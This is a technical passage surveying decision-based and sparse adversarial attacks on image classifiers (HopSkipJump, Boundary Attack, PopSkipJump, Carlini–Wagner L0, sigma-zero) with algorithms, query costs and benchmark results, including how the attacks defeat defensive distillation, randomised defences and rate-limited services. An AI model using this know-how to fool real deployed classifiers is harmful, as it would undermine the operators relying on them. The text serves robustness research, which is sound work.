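The versions of JSMA described so far all use the model's derivatives, but HopSkipJump uses only its labels. A single label gives very little information, because small changes to an image usually leave its label the same and often switch it only near the decision boundary. While JSMA changes the original image until its label switches, HopSkipJump starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and brings it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

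### Boundary Attack, the predecessor

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced this approach for deep networks with the Boundary Attack algorithm. An untargeted attack starts from an image of random pixels, redrawn until the model returns a wrong label. A targeted attack starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class.

Boundary Attack then takes a random walk. At each step, it moves the current image in a random direction that keeps the distance to the original the same, then moves it slightly towards the original. It keeps the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise discards it and tries another direction.

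The attack adjusts both step sizes. Along a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the label wrong. A much lower share means that the boundary bends too sharply for steps of that length, so the attack shortens them. It shortens the steps towards the original when too many of them fail, and it has converged when their length is practically zero.

Brendel and colleagues found that Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, a network for ImageNet photographs, the median of the mean squared change per feature was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. But Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and backwards 37 times, and Carlini–Wagner ran it about 16,000 times each way.

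Most of those queries do not affect the result. When a random step fails, Boundary Attack discards the image, although the failure shows that this direction leads back to the correct label. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use the failures as well as the successes.

### One round of the attack

Call the original image x\* and the model's probability for class c F_c. For an untargeted attack, with c\* as the original class, the score that decides success is

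$$S(x') = \max_{c\neq c^*} F_c(x') - F_{c^*}(x')$$

For a targeted attack, S is the target class's probability minus the highest probability among the other classes. S is positive when the attack has succeeded and zero on the decision boundary. The attacker can see only the sign of S, which Chen and colleagues write as φ(x'). It is 1 if the label is one the attacker wants and −1 otherwise.

The algorithm runs as follows:

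1. Find a starting image with φ = 1. For an untargeted attack, blend the original with more and more random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, take an image of the target class.
2. Search the straight line between this image and the original for the boundary. Query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label switches, and repeat. Stop just on the misclassified side, at a point x_t.
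3. Query many random points very close to x_t and use their labels to estimate the direction in which S increases fastest.
4. Move from x_t in that direction by its distance to the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the round. If the label there is the original one, halve the step until it is wrong again.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and finish with a last binary search when the rounds run out.

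Step 4 makes the perturbation larger and moves the image deeper into the misclassified region. The next binary search can then bring the image back towards the original along a line that meets the decision boundary closer to it.

For example, the model labels the four-pixel image from the first section, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), "vertical", and the label changes to "horizontal" once the second pixel is brighter than the third. Suppose the attack starts from (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5), which the model labels "horizontal". On the line from the original image to this starting point, the points halfway and a quarter of the way along are also "horizontal", but the point an eighth of the way along is "vertical". The boundary therefore lies between an eighth and a quarter of the way along, and repeatedly halving that interval narrows the search to the boundary point a sixth of the way along, at about (0.533,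 0.467, 0.467, 0.333).

The estimation step should now find that brightening pixel 2 and darkening pixel 3 increases S fastest. With an exact estimate, the first rounds go like this:

| | L2 distance to the original | Cosine between the line from the original and the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| After the first binary search | 0.105 | 0.67 |
| After the second | 0.077 | 0.91 |
| After the third | 0.073 | 0.97 |
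| Nearest boundary point | 0.071 | 1 |

The last row has a cosine of 1 because the shortest line to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. The random start changed pixels 1 and 4, which does nothing to move the image toward "horizontal". Those changes shrink each time the search pulls the image back.

For L∞ distance, the attack changes two steps. It moves every feature by the same amount, using only the signs of the estimated gradient, as FGSM does. To return to the boundary, it caps how far each feature may differ from the original and searches for the smallest cap that keeps the label wrong.

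### A gradient from labels

Chen and colleagues draw B random directions u_b, each of length 1, and query the points at a small distance δ from x_t in those directions. The basic estimate multiplies each direction by +1 or −1 according to the label, and takes the average:

$$\widetilde{\nabla S}(x_t,\delta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

On the toy image, directions that brighten pixel 2 relative to pixel 3 give the label "horizontal" and enter the average unchanged. Directions that do the opposite give "vertical", and the minus sign reverses them, so they also brighten pixel 2 relative to pixel 3. Pixels 1 and 4 don't affect the label here, so their changes are as often positive as negative and cancel out as the number of directions grows.

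The estimate gets worse if x_t is slightly off the boundary, because most of the labels are then the same. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average label, which Chen and colleagues call a baseline:

$$\widehat{\nabla S}(x_t,\delta) = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left(\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)-\overline{\phi}\right)u_b, \qquad \overline{\phi}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)$$

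Suppose 90 of 100 points are misclassified. The average label is 0.8, so the directions of those 90 points each get a weight of 0.2, and the other 10 each get −1.8. Each of the 10 points across the boundary therefore counts nine times as much as each of the 90.

How good is an estimate from 100 labels? Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. For n queries around a point exactly on the boundary of a model with d input features, it comes to

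$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi(d-1)}{2n}}}$$

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 features, so 100 queries give a cosine of 0.14, or an angle of about 82 degrees. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 1,600 queries, and a cosine of 0.9 about 20,600.

Such a poor estimate is still useful early in the attack. Suppose the boundary is flat and the line from the original meets it at a shallow angle, with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient. If the attack then takes a step as long as its current distance from the original, in a direction whose cosine to the gradient is 0.14, the next binary search ends about 41% closer to the original, even though nearly all of the movement was parallel to the boundary.

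Close to the best point, the same imprecision can make the result worse. At a cosine of 0.9, the tenth round's step would typically move the image about 2% further from the original, because the sideways part of the step outweighs the useful part. This is a good reason for the attack to use more queries and shorter steps as it goes on. In round t, HopSkipJump increases the number of directions in proportion to √t and divides the step by √t.

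### Why the estimate works only near the boundary

This estimate needs a point near the boundary, because the neighbours of a distant point all have the same label. How near the point must be depends on δ and on the number of features, d. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the gradient. A random move of length δ therefore changes the distance to the boundary by only about δ/√d, or roughly 2% of δ.

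The table below extends the calculation of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues to points off a flat boundary and shows how quickly the estimate deteriorates. The first column gives the distance from the boundary in multiples of δ/√d, and the last two give the number of queries needed for the same accuracy, relative to a point on the boundary.

| Distance from the boundary | Neighbours on the other side | Queries needed, basic estimate | Queries needed, with baseline |
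|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 55 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 8,100 | 44 |

The baseline helps a great deal, but only if some labels differ. At a distance of 3, all 100 queries in a batch would return the same label about 87% of the time, and subtracting the average would then leave zero for every query.

Chen and colleagues choose the precision of the binary search and the size of δ together to avoid this. For L2 distance, the search stops when it has narrowed the boundary down to a fraction θ of the line, and δ is a fixed fraction of the line's length:

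$$\theta = d^{-3/2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{length of the line}}{d}$$

The largest possible search error is then δ/√d, which corresponds to the second row of the table. In the paper's tests on a CIFAR-10 network, multiplying or dividing δ by 10 or 100 lowered the average cosine between the estimated and true gradients. The baseline helped most when δ was badly chosen. The paper is inconsistent about the size of δ, since the appendix with these tests gives a recommended value ten times the one above.

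The exact value of δ probably matters less than its ratio to the search threshold. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues increased δ by several orders of magnitude and relaxed the threshold by the same factor, the final distances on ordinary deep networks hardly changed.

### What the theorems assume

Chen and colleagues prove three results, none of which covers the whole attack. The first concerns an idealised version that knows the exact gradient of S and lands exactly on the boundary each round. Writing r_t for the cosine in the toy example's table, and using a step equal to the current distance times t^(−q), they show that

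$$0 \le 1-r_t \le c\,t^{\,q-1} \qquad \text{for } \tfrac{1}{2}<q<1$$

So r_t approaches 1, which means the line from the original ends up at a right angle to the boundary. The proof assumes a two-class classifier and a twice-differentiable score S whose gradient changes gradually and never comes close to zero on the boundary. The bound also shrinks slowly; with q = 0.75, making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

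A right angle does not guarantee that the attack has found the nearest boundary point, because a curved boundary can meet the line from the original at a right angle in several places. The attack may settle at a distant point. Brendel and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Boundary Attack ten times on the same photograph. The runs ended at two clearly different perturbations, though both were about equally small.

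HopSkipJump's actual step corresponds to q = 0.5, just outside the theorem's range. Chen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against steps that shrink faster, steps that don't shrink relative to the distance, three constant steps and a grid search over step sizes. HopSkipJump's step reached the smallest distances for a given number of queries. The constant steps did worst, and the grid search used extra queries at the start and matched HopSkipJump's step only later.

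The second theorem concerns the direction of the estimate, averaged over infinitely many random directions:

$$\cos\angle\left(\mathbb{E}[\widetilde{\nabla S}],\nabla S\right) \ge 1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x_t)\|_2^2}$$

L measures how quickly the gradient changes from point to point, so L divided by the size of the gradient describes how sharply the boundary can bend. As δ shrinks to zero, the average estimate approaches the gradient's direction. HopSkipJump makes δ proportional to 1/d because the formula contains the product δd. But the theorem assumes that x_t lies exactly on the boundary, and it does not limit the random error of a single batch. For a CIFAR-10 image and 100 queries, that random error is much larger than the error in the average estimate.

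According to the third theorem, the baseline makes the estimate less variable if the labels are uneven enough. For a batch of 100, a split of roughly 55 to 45 is sufficient.

### The query bill for a CIFAR-10 image

A 32×32 image with three colour channels has d = 3,072 values. For an attack under L2 distance, the search threshold is 3,072^(−3/2), or about one part in 170,000. Each binary search takes 18 queries, because 17 halvings divide the line into only 131,072 parts, while 18 divide it into 262,144.

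Chen and colleagues start with 100 directions per gradient estimate and use 100√t in round t. The tenth round therefore takes 316 queries.

| Ten rounds | Queries |
|---|---|
| Gradient estimates | about 2,250 |
| Eleven binary searches, including the last | 198 |
| Testing the step size | at least 10 |
| Total, without finding a starting image | about 2,460 |

The gradient estimates use more than 90% of the queries. At this rate, 1,000 queries are enough for about 5 rounds, 5,000 for about 16, and 20,000 for about 43.

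Chen and colleagues write that their choice of threshold makes the number of queries grow only logarithmically with the number of features, but this is true only of the binary search, which needs 18 queries for a 32×32 colour image and 26 for a 224×224 one. The larger image has 49 times as many features, so estimating the gradient's direction equally accurately takes about 49 times as many queries. With 100 queries on the larger image, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is only 0.02.

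### Results at different budgets

The main experiments compare HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack and Opt Attack, another decision-based method that estimates gradients by querying the model. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images that a 20-layer ResNet had classified correctly. The table gives the median L2 distance between each adversarial example and its original image.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
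|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Untargeted: Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| Untargeted: Opt Attack | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Targeted: HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Targeted: Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| Targeted: Opt Attack | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 |

A distance of 0.56 corresponds to a typical change of less than 3 brightness levels out of 255 in each feature. HopSkipJump's lead over Boundary Attack is largest at 5,000 queries, where its untargeted distance is 11 times smaller. By 20,000 queries it is only about twice as small, and on MNIST the two attacks are nearly equal, at 1.48 and 1.50. These figures support the claim that HopSkipJump is faster, but they don't show that it would find smaller perturbations if both attacks ran until they converged. Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000 queries, and Boundary Attack may need more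 than a million.

HopSkipJump's lead over Boundary Attack is larger under L∞ distance, which Boundary Attack was not designed for. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples for about 70% of CIFAR-10 images without changing any feature by more than 8 brightness levels. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that.

Chen and colleagues also compare HopSkipJump with white-box attacks. The targeted Carlini–Wagner attack has an average L2 distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10, and they estimate that targeted HopSkipJump reaches this distance with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. However, they are comparing HopSkipJump's median with Carlini–Wagner's average, which a few difficult images can raise considerably, so we can conclude only that the two attacks achieve comparable distances.

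### Defended models

HopSkipJump needs only labels, so a defence that only hides or flattens the gradients should have little effect on it. One such defence, defensive distillation, reduced the success rate of the probability version of JSMA to 0.1% on MNIST. With a limit of 0.3 on the L∞ distance, HopSkipJump still fooled a distilled MNIST network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000.

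Brendel and colleagues had already shown the same weakness in distillation with Boundary Attack. Distilling an MNIST network raised the attack's mean squared perturbation only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On CIFAR-10, distillation more than doubled it, from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the perturbation was still far too small to notice.

Adversarial training resisted the attack much better. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on Mądry and colleagues' publicly available MNIST model, and the attack succeeded on 11.0% of images within the same L∞ limit, even with 50,000 queries per image. The white-box I-FGSM attack, which has full access to the weights, succeeded on only 7.4%, so HopSkipJump's failures here are weak evidence against its search method.

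### Targeted attacks on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used 100 photographs and a 50-layer ResNet. The median L2 distances show how much more a targeted attack has to change large images.

| ImageNet, ResNet | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Untargeted: Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Targeted: HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
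| Targeted: Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |

After 1,000 queries, a targeted adversarial example still differs from the original by about 47 brightness levels in a typical feature and looks like a mixture of two photographs. After 20,000 queries, the difference is about 7 levels for the targeted attack and less than 1 for the untargeted attack. The targeted Carlini–Wagner attack reaches an L2 distance of 0.96 on ImageNet, and targeted HopSkipJump is still far above that distance after 25,000 queries.

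The target class itself accounts for part of the difference. This effect appears on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes but images no larger than CIFAR-10's. At 1,000 queries on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the untargeted distance is 0.20 and the targeted distance is 6.12.

The starting image is another likely cause. An untargeted attack starts from a noisy version of the original, whereas a targeted one starts from an unrelated photograph in the target class. Chen and colleagues suspect that this sometimes leaves the attack stuck at a distant boundary point, and they suggest looking for better starting images. An adversarial example made on another model could serve as one.

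### ResNet and DenseNet

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues ran the same attacks on two architectures, a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet. They conclude that the choice of architecture makes little difference to decision-based attacks if the training method and the data are the same. Here are HopSkipJump's median L2 distances:

| | ResNet, 1,000 queries | DenseNet, 1,000 queries | ResNet, 20,000 queries | DenseNet, 20,000 queries |
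|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 | 1.75 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100, targeted | 6.12 | 5.10 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

At 20,000 queries the results for the two networks are close. The attack needs slightly smaller perturbations on DenseNet in three of the four settings and larger ones in the fourth. At 1,000 queries the gap is wider, and the targeted distance on CIFAR-10 is 45% larger for ResNet. The distances depend far more on the data set and the attack's goal than on which of these two networks is attacked.

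The comparison has one network of each kind per data set, and both architectures pass the outputs of earlier layers directly to later ones, so we can't infer much from it about designs that differ more. It also measures only how far each network's boundary lies from the original images. Two networks can have boundaries at the same distance but in completely different directions, and an adversarial example made on one would then fail against the other.

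### Where the method struggles

Some models have no gradient to estimate because their output jumps from one value to another instead of changing smoothly. Chen and colleagues tested this case with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a preliminary step that turned each MNIST pixel black or white. Near the boundary, a tiny random change can affect the label only through pixels almost exactly at the black–white threshold, so the estimate probably reflects the effect of very few pixels at a time.

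HopSkipJump still worked, but how well depended on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a small increase is enough to turn a black pixel white, and about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With a threshold of 0.5, the median distance fell to 3 only after 3,000 queries, and it took 25,000 to bring 99% of images within that distance. Boundary Attack did worse on the second forest, with a median distance of 5 even after 25,000 queries.

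Random outputs are a more serious obstacle. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a share of an MNIST classifier's output labels with random wrong ones.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The numbers are median L2 distances divided by the square root of the number of features. Replacing 5% of the labels nearly quadruples the distance. Querying the model three times and taking the majority label helps, but it roughly triples the number of queries and isn't enough when 10% of the labels are replaced.

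The binary search is the part of the attack most sensitive to wrong labels. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, only about 40% of 18-step searches contain no error, and a search cannot recover from one. For example, if the model returns a wrong label for a point that isn't adversarial, the search continues between that point and the original, where no image is adversarial, and so ends at one that isn't. The gradient estimate is much less sensitive, because a wrong label changes only one term of a long average. With 5% of the signs reversed at random, it needs about 23% more queries for the same accuracy.

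Other kinds of randomness do affect the estimate badly. If the model draws its label at random according to its class probabilities, two classes are almost equally likely throughout a band around the boundary. HopSkipJump's δ is so small that all its test points fall inside this band, where the labels are nearly random. PopSkipJump, a variant by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, uses a much larger δ, about 1,700 times as large for a CIFAR-10 image. It also replaces the binary search with one that tracks how likely each boundary position is, and it increases the number of queries to match the noise.

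When tested on several defences that randomise the input or the network, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as HopSkipJump's on the undefended models. Randomness therefore increases the number of queries the attack needs without moving the boundary further away. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump may need a million queries.

These results qualify the claim by Chen and colleagues that random gradients do not stop HopSkipJump. They tested only region-based classification, in which the model labels many random points around the input and returns the majority label. The vote removes most of the randomness except close to the boundary. HopSkipJump still became unstable there until they raised the search threshold to 0.01.

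A small δ can also cause problems for an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files. If the current CIFAR-10 image is an L2 distance of 3 from the original, the test points differ from the current image by about 0.005 of a brightness level in a typical feature. Saving them in a file with 256 levels per channel would round away nearly all of these differences, and the service would keep receiving the same picture. PopSkipJump uses a larger δ, about 8 levels per feature, which rounding would not remove.

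HopSkipJump can run quickly even when a service limits the rate of queries. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, which is enough for 20,000 queries in about 11 minutes. A system that watches for long runs of nearly identical images would be harder to get past, because the attack sends such runs to estimate the gradient. They also suggest adding an "unknown" label for inputs on which the model is unsure, which would put a wide strip between the classes in place of the boundary that HopSkipJump relies on.

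Later decision-based attacks are mostly designed to use fewer queries. *Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) describes several that choose their random directions more carefully, and *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) avoids estimating the gradient altogether.

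## Which attacks do best on the model they are aimed at

An attack can do well by one measure and badly by another. Combey and colleagues compared uncapped, non-targeted Taylor JSMA with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Taylor JSMA fooled the network on every image, while FGSM fooled it on 88.2% of images at 0.05, the best ε they tried. But FGSM was much faster and changed no feature by more than 0.05, whereas Taylor JSMA pushes every feature it picks to full brightness. The average L2 distances were close, 2.93 for Taylor JSMA and 2.74 for FGSM, because thousands of small changes can add up to the same distance as a few large ones.

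The "most effective" attack can mean the one with the highest success rate within a set perturbation size, the smallest perturbation, the fewest queries or the least computing time. The first two are closely linked, since an attack's median distance is the perturbation size at which it succeeds on half the images. A label-only attack that needs slightly larger perturbations than a white-box attack is solving a harder problem, so it makes sense to rank attacks only against others with the same access to the model, and by one measure at a time.

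### Carlini–Wagner L0 and JSMA

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds two in each round. The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner works in the opposite direction. It starts with a perturbation that may change every pixel, then removes pixels one at a time:

1. Run the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on the pixels that may still change.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the derivative of the attack's objective at that pixel, which estimates how much the change helped.
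3. Return the least helpful pixel to its original value and keep it there.
4. Go back to step 1, starting from the previous solution. When the L2 attack fails, keep the last adversarial example that worked.

On the toy image with "horizontal" as the target, the L2 attack brightens pixel 2 and darkens pixel 3 by about 0.05 each. Pixels 1 and 4 contribute nothing, so the L0 attack freezes them first. It then freezes pixel 2 or 3, and the other has to change by just over 0.1. JSMA's single-pixel rule also changes one pixel, but raises it by 0.6.

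Carlini and Wagner ran both attacks on 1,000 test images from each data set, with no limit on how many pixels they could change. The table gives the average number changed.

| | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 |
| JSMA with logits | 20 | 56 | 20 | 58 |
| JSMA with probabilities | 17 | 45 | 25 | 110 |

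Every attack in the table succeeded on all images, so they differ only in the size of the perturbation. For a random target on MNIST, JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's attack. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less certain because a pixel that changes in all three colour channels can be counted in two ways. Carlini and Wagner write that they evaluated both but list only one number per attack. MNIST images are grey, so the problem does not arise there.

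The lead over the logit version of JSMA is also uncertain. For the easiest target on MNIST, Wiyatno and Xu's average for the probability version was 17.9, close to the 17 in this table, but their average for the logit version was 52, compared with 20 here.

Combey and colleagues later ran the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack on their own CIFAR-10 network. It succeeded in 99.9% of attempts and changed 25 features on average, compared with 46 for JSMA and 37 for Taylor JSMA. The true gap is probably larger, because the two JSMA attacks could change at most 3.7% of the features, so their averages leave out the images that needed more changes. But the Carlini–Wagner figure comes from only 100 images, because the attack took about an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples from one image, while the JSMA variants took 100 seconds.

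Carlini and Wagner report a much smaller difference in speed, with their L0 attack 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA even after they made the CleverHans version of JSMA 50 times faster. They declined to publish exact times, which depend largely on the code, because they had written some attacks to process many images at once and others to process one at a time.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" lists a 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet because the attack needed too much computation to run. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image. It changed an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels when any wrong label counted as success, and 410 when the target label was chosen at random.

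### σ-zero and other recent sparse attacks

Gradient methods cannot minimise L0 distance directly. A feature counts as changed or unchanged, so the count stays constant under almost any small adjustment and its derivative is zero. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

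σ-zero counts a change of 0.3 as 0.99 of a feature, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. It minimises the sum of these values divided by the number of features, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the label is still correct and 0 once it is wrong. The divided sum can never exceed 1, so fooling the model always takes priority over changing fewer features. σ-zero doesn't need the constant *c* that the Carlini–Wagner attack has to search for to balance these two goals.

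Each step of σ-zero goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Move the image against the gradient and keep every feature between 0 and 1.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ back to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ slightly if the image is now adversarial, and lower it slightly if it is not.
5. Shorten the step size and repeat, keeping the adversarial example with the fewest changed features.

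The third step is needed because the smooth count on its own leaves tiny changes in every feature. On the toy image, the first step turns pixel 2 white and pixel 3 black, which gives the label "horizontal" with two changed pixels. Later steps can undo one of these changes, whereas JSMA never restores a pixel it has changed.

The Brendel–Bethge attack came closest to σ-zero in their tests. It starts from an image that is already misclassified and uses gradients to follow the decision boundary towards the original image. They also tested the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) and VFGA, which adds random noise to selected features. The table gives the median number of changed features, with seconds per image in brackets.

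| Model | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge | FMN | VFGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained for L∞ | 11 (0.7) | 16 (4.7) | 26 (0.6) | 24 (0.6) |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L1 attacks | 32 (0.4) | 34 (5.3) | 52 (0.2) | 51 (0.3) |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 5 (1.2) | 7 (232) | 12 (0.7) | 14 (1.2) |
| ImageNet, trained to resist L∞ attacks | 23 (5.7) | 31 (178) | 58 (4.3) | 66 (34) |

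FMN is a little faster than σ-zero, but it changes between 1.6 and 2.5 times as many features. Brendel–Bethge changes almost as few features as σ-zero but takes minutes per ImageNet image. It also depends heavily on its starting point. Its figures in the table are for runs that started from an image that was already adversarial. Without one, it succeeded on only 14.7% of images for the first model in the table.

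σ-zero's lead is smaller at a fixed budget. With at most 24 changed features on the first CIFAR-10 model, it fooled the network on 77.1% of images, and Sparse-RS, a random search that needs only the model's scores, on 72.5%. On one of the two MNIST networks, Sparse-RS came out slightly ahead, at 98.9% to 98.1%.

Cinà and colleagues did not test JSMA or the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, so σ-zero can only be compared with JSMA indirectly. Maximal JSMA changed an average of 17.4 features on Wiyatno and Xu's undefended CIFAR-10 network. σ-zero's median was 11 on a network trained to resist attacks, which should have been harder to fool. This suggests that σ-zero finds smaller perturbations, but the networks differ, and the JSMA figure is a mean while the σ-zero figure is a median.

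The difference in computation and memory is much clearer. σ-zero needs one gradient per step and doesn't compare pairs of features. It used 0.84 gigabytes of memory for a batch of 16 ImageNet images on the ResNet-18, while a single table of feature pairs in JSMA would take about 91 gigabytes for one image.

### The AttackBench rankings

Developers usually test a new attack against older ones on models and settings they choose themselves. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared attacks under the same conditions. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 white-box attacks on the same five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Every attack was untargeted, used its default settings and could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε that still worked, so that they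 could compare all attacks by distance.

They score each attack by its "optimality", which compares it with the best result that any of the attacks found for each image. They define it through the area under a curve of accuracy against perturbation size, and this works out to

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\text{mean}\left(\varepsilon_0-\min(d_i,\varepsilon_0)\right)}{\text{mean}\left(\varepsilon_0-d_i^*\right)}$$

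where d_i is the attack's distance on image i, d_i\* is the smallest distance any attack found for it, and ε₀ is the largest of these smallest distances. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

An attack can score high even if its perturbations are much larger than necessary. Suppose the hardest image requires a perturbation of 20 and all the others require 1. An attack that needs 2 for each of the others still scores (20 − 2) / (20 − 1), or about 95%. The scores are useful for ranking attacks under one distance, but 95% under L∞ and 95% under L0 can mean quite different things.

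These are some of the scores on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five models. APGD, or Auto-PGD, is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size. DDN is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately.

| Distance | Among the best | Lower down |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | L0 version of PGD 66.7% |
| L2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9% | DeepFool 40.6%, L2 version of FGSM 37.9% |
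| L∞ | APGD 97.5%, I-FGSM 94.6% | FGSM 62.9%, Carlini–Wagner 62.5%, DeepFool 46.8% |

The limit of 2,000 passes partly explains Carlini–Wagner's low score. Most implementations of that attack take 10,000 steps for each value of *c*, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it drastically. DeepFool also scored low, but its L2 attack took 21 seconds, compared with 278 for DDN, so it remains a reasonable choice when speed matters more than minimizing the distance.

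σ-zero came first under L0 on ImageNet too, with 99.8%. Some of the researchers who built AttackBench also developed σ-zero, but all attacks faced the same limits and the code is public. The order below first place depends on the model. VFGA scored 94.3% on a model with a certified defence, second only to σ-zero, but 66.9% on an undefended network, where FMN beat it comfortably.

AttackBench lists JSMA among its attacks, but its L0 rankings have no results for JSMA or the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, so they don't show how JSMA compares with current sparse attacks. However, an attack from 2016 made clearly smaller perturbations than JSMA, and JSMA is limited to small inputs, while several newer attacks are not. JSMA is therefore a weak choice for finding the smallest L0 perturbation today, though it is still useful as a simple baseline.

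Two implementations of the same attack can differ in score more than two different attacks do. On CIFAR-10 under L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. By default, the Toolbox restarts the attack from five random points, which used up the 2,000 passes before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet under L2, the original code scored only 36.2%, while another library's version with a different loss scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that made some attacks crash. When a paper reports a low success rate for an attack, the cause may therefore be a poor implementation.

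### Attacks that see only labels

AttackBench covers only attacks that use gradients, so it does not rank HopSkipJump. Mahmood and Rathbun survey 20 black-box attacks that appeared between 2019 and early 2021. Seven of them need only labels: HopSkipJump, qFool, GeoDA, QEBA, RayS, SurFree and NonLinear-BA. The survey compiles the results that each attack's own developers reported on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

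It therefore compares published numbers and has the weakness that AttackBench was built to avoid. Mahmood and Rathbun address this by setting out when two success rates can be compared, based on what the attacker knows and which limits apply. HopSkipJump's results show why this is necessary. Its median untargeted L2 distance on a CIFAR-10 ResNet was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 5,000. Because these are medians, a paper could correctly report a 50% success rate for either setting, and a 60% rate for a rival attack at some other distance or number of queries would not show that the rival was better.

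The number of queries an attack uses means little without the distance between its adversarial image and the original. Mahmood and Rathbun write that SurFree can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. HopSkipJump starts from a misclassified image, so it often has one after its first few queries, but that image may look nothing like the original. With 500 queries, it completes about three rounds on a CIFAR-10 image. It is more informative to compare the distance each attack has reached after those 500 queries.

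Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and HopSkipJump did better at every query budget they tested. The newest label-only attack in the survey dates from February 2021, so the survey cannot show which such attack performs best now.

### Network traffic and other tables

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, but companies also use classifiers on tables. An intrusion-detection system, for example, takes a row of numbers describing a network connection and labels it benign or malicious. NSL-KDD, a standard data set for this task, describes each connection with 41 attributes, which become 121 features between 0 and 1 once the text categories are turned into numbers.

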